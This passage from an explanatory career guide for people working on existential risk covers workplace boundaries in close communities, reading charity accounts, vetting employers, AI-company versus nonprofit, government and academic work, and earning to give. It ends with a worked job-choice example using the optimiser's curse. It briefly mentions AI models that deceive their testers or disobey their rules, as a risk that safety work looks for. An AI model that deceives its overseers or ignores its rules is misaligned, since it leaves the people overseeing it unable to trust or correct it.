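Pace later advised anyone working for the founders to sign a legal employment contract, get every financial agreement in writing and take a salary by bank transfer, which is good advice for anyone joining a small employer. Nonlinear says that its founders no longer live with employees, that it has dropped its earlier pay arrangement, and that all its staff now work remotely.

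### Are close communities good for an organisation?

People who trust one another can act quickly, which was valuable at FHI. It held very few planning meetings, and its best operations staff joined in the research discussions, so they understood what they were helping with. Early in the pandemic, its researchers set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Donors offered to fund a larger version, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. A stricter organisation might never have started the project. Shared purpose also attracts people a nonprofit could not otherwise afford, and some of FHI's administrators could have earned far more elsewhere.

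One former member told Sandberg that copying FHI's structure without its people and culture would achieve nothing. That is probably true of FHI's research, but its culture did not get contracts signed or keep the faculty's support.

The argument against close communities is that they make disagreement risky. If your boss is also your landlord, your friend and the reference for your next job, you could lose your home, your social life and your prospects at the same time by leaving. Alice and Chloe said they were afraid to speak publicly, and Nonlinear said many of its supporters were also afraid to. If both are right, anyone relying on gossip would have heard a distorted version from each side.

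A commenter on Pace's post objected that the community encourages experiments with poor boundaries, then blames individuals when one fails. It is better to set ordinary limits in advance. Colleagues can be close friends as long as somebody outside the friendship decides their pay and hears their complaints, and nobody's housing depends on keeping a job.

### Reading a charity's accounts

Reading an organisation's public accounts takes about an hour. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer has free copies of most Forms 990, and the Charity Commission's online register has accounts for charities in England and Wales.

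| What to check | Form 990 | UK accounts | Reason to ask more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Part I, line 12 | Statement of financial activities | A sharp fall, or one very large grant |
| Pay | Part I, lines 5 and 15, and Part VII | Note on staff costs | Leaders' pay rising much faster than other staff's |
| Reserves | Part X, lines 27 and 28 | Reserves policy and note on funds | Very little unrestricted money |
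| Related parties | Part VI, line 2, and Schedule L | Notes on related parties and trustees' expenses | Loans, rent or contracts that benefit insiders |
| Control | Part VI, lines 1b, 5, 12a, 13 and 15a | Trustees' annual report | Few independent directors, or missing policies |

Revenue can be misleading because American accounting rules usually require charities to record an unconditional multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it. A charity that wins a three-year, $9 million grant may show a large surplus in the first year and large losses in the next two, although nothing has gone wrong.

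Line 5 of Part I of the US Form 990 gives the number of people employed at any time in the calendar year, including those who left, so dividing total pay and benefits (line 15) by it will understate a normal full-time salary. Part VII names the directors and senior staff, with their pay and weekly hours. UK accounts usually don't name the best-paid staff, but they give the number paid more than £60,000, in bands of £10,000.

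In Part VI, the charity reports its number of independent directors on line 1b, and family and business ties between the people in charge on line 2. Unmarried partners don't count as family, so a couple running a charity together may not appear there. The charity states on line 5 whether it discovered a significant theft or misuse of its assets that year. The other lines cover whether independent people approved the director's pay, and whether the charity has written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, though a "yes" shows only that a policy exists.

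Suppose a charity's website lists 12 staff, but its latest Form 990 lists 22 employees for the year. The charity spent $2 million that year and has $400,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough for about 2.4 months at that rate. Schedule L shows that it paid $90,000 in rent to a company the director owns. There may be innocent explanations, such as ten summer interns and a director who offered a cheap office when nobody else would, but a candidate can now ask specifically about the staff count, the reserves and the rent.

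Some employers don't file separate accounts. A project with a fiscal sponsor is included in the sponsor's return, and a university centre is included in the university's accounts. The smallest American charities file only a brief electronic notice. Someone considering a job at FHI needed to know which university official could block a hire, and Form 990 would not have helped with that.

### What to ask former staff and the employer

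You can see who has left by comparing the current staff page with old copies, which the Internet Archive often keeps. If four of last year's ten staff are gone, turnover is 40%, but in such a small team two people going to graduate school could account for half of it. Who left and how suddenly matter more than the turnover rate. Several senior people leaving within a few months without new jobs is a worse sign than the same number of fellows finishing their terms.

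Two or three half-hour calls with people who left in the past couple of years, including at least one the employer didn't suggest, will usually reveal more than the financial accounts. One former Nonlinear employee recalled Pace asking her a good question, which was what she would tell a friend who wanted to work there. It also helps to ask for facts, such as whether the organisation paid on time and what happened to the last person who openly disagreed with the director. Similar stories from people who barely know each other deserve much more weight than a single bitter one, which may reflect a personal quarrel.

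A former employee who refuses to talk may be busy or have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer even truthfully. A candidate can ask the employer whether its contracts or severance agreements include such a term, and whether staff may reveal that it exists. An informal understanding can have the same effect. According to Pace, Woods told him she expected employees not to speak badly of her, and in return she would not speak badly of them. Confidentiality about security flaws or dangerous biology, by contrast, is often necessary.

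Before accepting an offer, a candidate can ask to read the policies on pay, expenses, complaints and relationships between managers and staff. A new group of four people may not have written them all yet, which is forgivable if it will put the important terms in the contract. It is much more worrying if complaints can go only to the director or the director's partner.

A candidate can ask about the last project the organisation stopped to learn whether staff can change a leader's mind. A good answer includes who first raised doubts, who made the decision and how long it took. If the director ended the project alone and the staff found out afterwards, the candidate can expect to be left out of similar decisions.

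The last question is who can dismiss the director. "The board" is only a partial answer, because in some nonprofits the founder can appoint and remove board members. The candidate also needs to know how many votes a dismissal takes, who chooses the people voting, and whether staff can contact them without going through the director. The best time to ask is after receiving a written offer, when an awkward question is less likely to lose the candidate the post, but before resigning from another job.

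## Comparing a nonprofit job with the alternatives

A good nonprofit job can still be the wrong choice for someone who could do more good elsewhere. Many people who want to reduce existential risk could also work for an AI company, a government or a university, start an organisation, or earn money to give away.

### Safety work at a frontier AI developer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), mostly studying the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help decide what character and rules its Claude models should have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the move and answers the usual objections to it.

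Carlsmith argues that AI companies are "uniquely and/or unusually well-positioned" to set an example of how to test for danger, share evidence of danger that people will believe, and support regulation. He also wanted "more direct contact with the reality" of AI development, which he had written about from a distance. A nonprofit researcher who invents a safeguard has to persuade a company to try it, while a company employee may be able to test it on an upcoming model that no outsider has seen.

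The main objection to working at Anthropic is complicity. Carlsmith himself thinks the technology it is building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He still thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He adds that even if the company does more harm than good, one person's work there could still reduce the harm.

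People at any AI company could make the second reply, so its strength depends on the work they do. It is convincing from someone whose job is to look for signs that a model is deceiving its testers, but much weaker from an engineer whose "safety" work mainly makes the model easier to sell.

Working at a company doesn't guarantee that a particular job matters, either. Carlsmith concedes that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their rules, in which case better rules wouldn't help much.

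Commercial pressure is a separate worry. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a critical essay from 2026, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2022 that the company shouldn't race ahead or build bigger models than its rivals. The essay contrasts this with Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026. A high valuation means slowing down would cost shareholders far more, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise.

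Many of those shareholders are staff. One commenter asked Carlsmith why someone who helps to shape Claude would accept shares that might lose value if he called for a halt. An Anthropic employee replied that he had hardly ever thought about the value of his shares when arguing for costly safety measures. Another commenter fairly pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own security and family, and said he might give them up later. Someone who judges whether a model is safe to release has more reason to refuse shares than someone in an administrative job.

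Before joining, Carlsmith also negotiated what he could publish. He needs approval to write about his work at Anthropic, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A less well-known applicant may not get such good terms, but can at least ask for the rules in writing.

He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk, and accepts that he is adding to the problem. A nonprofit or a ministry with two such people may gain more from a third than Anthropic would gain from another.

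### Government

Governments can require companies to do things that nonprofits can only request. Nonprofits spent years encouraging DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and from October 2027 a supplier that doesn't screen will lose every customer with federal life-science funding. An official who improves one clause of a policy like that may change how hundreds of companies behave.

The usual objection is that governments are slow. The central idea of the DNA policy was 20 years old when the White House adopted it. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years could reasonably decide not to spend a year waiting for a security clearance.

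But the pace of government action varies. Federal action on DNA screening, for example, became far more frequent from 2022. When a pandemic or a frightening incident makes ministers want a plan quickly, they mostly turn to people who already work for them, so years of waiting that seemed useless can prove worthwhile within a month. Nobody knows when that will happen, and an election may replace the minister first.

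Officials also give up some freedom to speak. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded an interview with a biosecurity expert who later joined the UK government on secondment, a temporary loan from one employer to another. The episode's page now has a note saying the views are entirely his own. A secondment is one of the less risky ways to try government work, because the person normally has a job to go back to.

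### Universities

An academic with a permanent post can work for ten years on a question that no grantmaker likes. This matters in a field where one funder provides more than half of the money. Academics can also teach, supervise doctoral students, and give evidence to a parliament without seeming to speak for a campaign.

Most academics don't start with a permanent post, though, and to get one they need papers in respected journals. A memo that persuades a ministry counts for little towards one. Carlsmith once dreamed of a career in academic philosophy, and describes his years at Open Philanthropy as a better version of it, "less constrained by the strictures of academia". Supporters of universities can reply that journals make researchers face critics from outside their own circle, which an institute that publishes on its own website can avoid. Journal review seems worth the delay for a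 theoretical argument, but it is less useful for a test of an AI model that will be obsolete before the referees reply.

80,000 Hours advises people who are torn between a doctorate and a nonprofit to try the nonprofit first, since working for a year or two before a doctorate does little harm to an academic career. Leaving academia straight after a doctorate, however, more or less ends an academic career. New PhDs who still want to be academics should therefore usually stay, because moving from a university to a nonprofit later is easier than moving back.

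### Starting an organisation

Coefficient Giving argues in its Project Tailwind appeal that founders are needed because "there are critical, unsolved problems that no one owns." If that is true of a particular problem, replaceability hardly matters, because nobody else would have done the work. The security of benchtop DNA machines may be one such problem, since staff at Sentinel Bio know of no one working on it full-time.

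Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute before his new nonprofit, Resolution, quickly won its $160 million grant. Few founders have his record. Most will spend much of their first year on bank accounts, contracts and recruitment. A good researcher may also turn out to be a poor manager, and this may only become clear after five employees have moved house for the job.

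Supporters of founding would say that a failed attempt does less harm than leaving an important problem alone. That is reasonable if the founder starts small. Three months of work under a fiscal sponsor, with one intended user who has agreed to try the result, would test the idea before anyone else gives up a job for it. The founder should also look for earlier attempts, since several groups may have tried and abandoned a problem that nobody is working on now.

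### Earning to give: asking the employer

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Its main advantage is flexibility. 80,000 Hours writes that "it's easier to switch donations than to switch jobs". A donor who loses confidence in AI control research can fund biosecurity the next month, while an AI control researcher might need years to retrain.

80,000 Hours recommends asking the nonprofit how large a donation it would value as much as your work. If you could give substantially more than that, it is probably better to keep earning and donate. The question should specify a yearly donation and compare hiring you with hiring the next-best candidate, not with leaving the role unfilled.

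Let x be the employer's answer, d the amount you would really donate each year, and k the good a dollar does at the best charity you know, divided by the good it does at this employer. Taking the job is better if:

x > k × d

Suppose an engineer could donate $150,000 a year by staying in her current job, and an evaluator tells her that hiring her rather than its second choice would be worth $300,000 a year in donations. If she would donate to the evaluator itself, she should take the job, because her work there is worth more to it than her donation. But if she knows a charity where money does three times as much good as it would at the evaluator, her donation is equivalent to giving the evaluator $450,000, and she should keep earning.

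The test can fail because a manager who wants to hire her has a reason to name a high figure. If the honest answer is $150,000, the two choices are equal even when k is 1. The test also leaves out what she would learn in each job and the value of flexibility if she expects to change her mind about which risk matters most, although an organisation that changes its own priorities offers some of the same benefit.

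Donors may also stop giving. Transformer notes that a popular pledge to give away 10% of one's income isn't legally binding, and quotes the philosopher Émile Torres on "value drift", the gradual loss of earlier ideals. If a donor has a 10% chance of stopping for good after each year, a ten-year plan will produce about six and a half years of donations on average. Nonprofit staff leave too, so a fair comparison discounts both the planned donations and the planned years of work.

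In a review written around 2017, 80,000 Hours thought that for people who would donate more than $100,000 a year, earning to give could compete with a job at an effective altruist organisation. It added that someone with an especially good fit at one of the larger organisations might do more good there than by donating $1 million a year. Both figures date from when the field had much less money.

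### How the new AI money changes the answer

By the estimates given earlier, the six main funders of AI safety gave about $476 million in 2025 and would give about $1.75 billion in 2026, 3.7 times as much. If the next dollar does half as much good when a field's funding doubles, as is commonly assumed, $150,000 donated in 2026 does as much good as about $41,000 did in 2025. The real fall in the value of a donation is probably smaller, since new organisations have created new uses for money, but it still favours working over donating.

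Grantmaking compares especially well with donating. In a recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient says it advises dozens of other funders, some of which could give billions. Coefficient's own $1 billion for 2026 comes to about $14 million for each of the roughly 70 people who work on it. A grantmaker who made their $14 million 1% more effective would add as much as a donor who gave $140,000.

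However, the new money won't reach every organisation. Transformer doubts that PauseAI or MIRI will get much of what Anthropic's staff give away. It also reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. A lawyer or dentist with no connection to AI may therefore do more good by funding these groups than by giving to a large institute. American election law also limits how much one person can give to a candidate, so one billionaire can't replace many small donors.

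The timing of a donation also matters. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a December 2025 post by Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio, suggested donating before the money from Anthropic donors arrived. A commenter added that someone who cares about a popular kind of technical research could pay for training now, so that there are people to hire when the funding comes. Many Anthropic employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a group that needs to pay a salary this winter can use a modest gift now.

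Anthropic's own staff are in an unusual position, because the company adds to what they pledge. An employee who commented on Carlsmith's post put the limit at half of an early employee's shares and a quarter of a later one's. With the three-to-one match for early employees, $100,000 of pledged shares becomes $400,000 for charity. A safety job there can thus be a way of earning to give too, and anyone comparing it with a nonprofit job should count both effects. (Someone joining now should ask what match, if any, is still on offer.)

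### Multiplying factors or adding scores

Many people compare jobs in a spreadsheet, scoring each one on several factors and adding up the results. The table shows how this can mislead.

| Score out of 10 | Famous institute | Small charity |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the risk | 9 | 6 |
| Quality of the plan | 9 | 6 |
| What you would add | 1 | 6 |
| Sum | 19 | 18 |
| Product | 81 | 216 |

The institute ranks first if you add the three factors and far behind if you multiply them. Multiplying is better here, because an excellent plan for an important risk is no reason to take a job in which you would change almost nothing. Adding makes sense for benefits that don't depend on one another, such as what you achieve in this job and what your new skills let you achieve in the next.

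Adding scores is also correct when they are logarithms, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. On 80,000 Hours' scale for comparing problems, two extra points mean roughly ten times as much good. Adding such a score to an ordinary mark out of ten for the quality of the staff would give a meaningless total.

Neither method is as precise as it looks. If you multiply four estimates that could each easily be off by a factor of two, the product could easily be off by a factor of four, even if the errors are independent and partly cancel. A weighted sum depends on the weights you choose. Doubling the weight on the last factor in the table changes the totals to 20 and 24, and the charity wins. If a reasonable change in the weights reverses the order, the totals don't settle which job is better.

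### The optimiser's curse

Someone who estimates the value of ten jobs and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average, because an estimate is more likely to come top if it is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the disappointment can be substantial.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanation for general readers, quotes an example in which every option has a true value of zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is 0.85 on average, and the highest of 30 is about 2. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

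The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse is expecting too much of the option chosen, which can happen even when that option is the best available. If all the estimates are equally reliable, correcting for the curse lowers them without changing their order.

The order of the options can change when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels include large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Someone who chose the box labelled 60 would get five fewer coins than if they had chosen the one labelled 50.

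Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before you studied that option. In the simplest case:

adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The prior variance measures how much jobs of this kind really differ, and the error variance measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. A very reliable estimate has a w close to 1 and hardly moves, while a wild guess has a w close to 0 and ends up near the prior mean.

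This adjustment doesn't always count against speculative work. If new organisations vary far more than old ones, their prior variance is also larger, so a high estimate is more credible.

### One decision worked through

Suppose a security engineer in London has four job offers. She turns down one from an AI developer because she doesn't want to help build frontier models, and one in Berkeley because her father is ill. She is right to treat these as limits instead of deducting points, because high enough scores on other criteria would outweigh any deduction. But she may want to check exactly what each limit rules out. If she objects only to making models more capable, a job protecting a developer's models from theft might be acceptable, and a Berkeley employer might let her work from London.

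Two offers remain. One is from a new nonprofit that is designing a way for inspectors to check what a data centre is doing. The other is from an established group that tests AI models. She estimates each job's value by multiplying the value of success, the chance of success and the share that depends on her:

- New nonprofit: 200 × 10% × 50% = 10
- Established group: 40 × 50% × 30% = 6

She has scored a dozen similar jobs before, and they averaged 3, so she uses 3 as her prior mean. The established group has a long record, and she thinks the error variance of that estimate equals the prior variance, so w is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The new nonprofit has only a plan. She puts its error variance at four times the prior variance, so w is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The adjusted values are:

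- New nonprofit: 3 + 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 4.4
- Established group: 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 4.5

The new nonprofit's four-point lead has disappeared, which is the useful result. The order has also reversed, but a difference of 0.1 is far too small to rely on, and the table shows how easily the order changes again.

| What she changes | New nonprofit | Established group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 4.5 |
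| Prior mean of 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Prior mean of 4 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| New nonprofit's error variance only twice the prior variance | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| New nonprofit's error variance nine times the prior variance | 3.7 | 4.5 |

There is no agreed way to choose a prior, so she would do better to look for a fact that would make one job clearly preferable. She thinks her own share of the new nonprofit's success could be anything from 30% to 70%, which would put the first estimate between 6 and 14. The chance of success could be anything from 2% to 30%, which would put the same estimate between 2 and 30. So she should investigate the chance of success by asking the officials who would have to use the method.

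Suppose a few calls to the officials make her estimate for the new nonprofit as reliable as the one for the established group, so that w rises to 0.5. If she still thinks the chance of success is 10%, the adjusted value is 3 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 6.5, and she should join the new nonprofit. If the officials' doubts lead her to lower the chance to 6%, her estimate falls to 6 and the two jobs are equal. Below 6%, she should join the established group, so she can use the calls to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.

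### Keeping the ability to leave

If she learns nothing from the calls, the jobs remain almost equal, and being able to leave a bad choice matters more. Suppose the true values of such jobs have a standard deviation of 2. After the adjustment, her remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.8 for the new nonprofit and 1.4 for the established group. To simplify the calculation, she assumes that each job is equally likely to turn out one standard deviation better or worse than expected, and that she will know which after six months. If the job is worse, she moves to the other employer.

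| Where she starts | Value over two years if she has to stay | Value if she can switch after six months |
|---|---|---|
| New nonprofit | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| Established group | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Being able to switch adds 1.4 if she starts at the new nonprofit and 1.0 if she starts at the established group. Each gain is at least five times the difference between the jobs if she has to stay in the one she chooses. The real gain would be smaller, because six months may not be enough to judge the work and the other employer may have filled its post. Still, she should put some effort into keeping the second option open, for example by asking the employer she turns down whether she could apply again next year.

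Money often stops people from leaving a job. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic even if its shares lost value. The amounts are smaller at a nonprofit, but six months of savings give the same freedom to leave. A visa tied to the employer, a partner who has just changed jobs to move with you, or a child settling into a new school can be harder to deal with than money. 80,000 Hours notes that many of these organisations are in a handful of cities, so a second job may be close to the first. People with family elsewhere may have to choose between moving and working remotely, and some find remote work demotivating.

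It also helps to decide in advance what would make you resign, because people get used to things gradually. Carlsmith wrote publicly that he would see it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he couldn't do the writing he wanted to there. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself in an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, said that concrete signs of malice in an AI capable of unlimited harm would make him want no part in building it. The engineer could plan for something more ordinary, such as starting to apply elsewhere if no official has agreed to try the inspection method after a year. She should tell a friend about this plan now, while she has no reason to make excuses for her employer.
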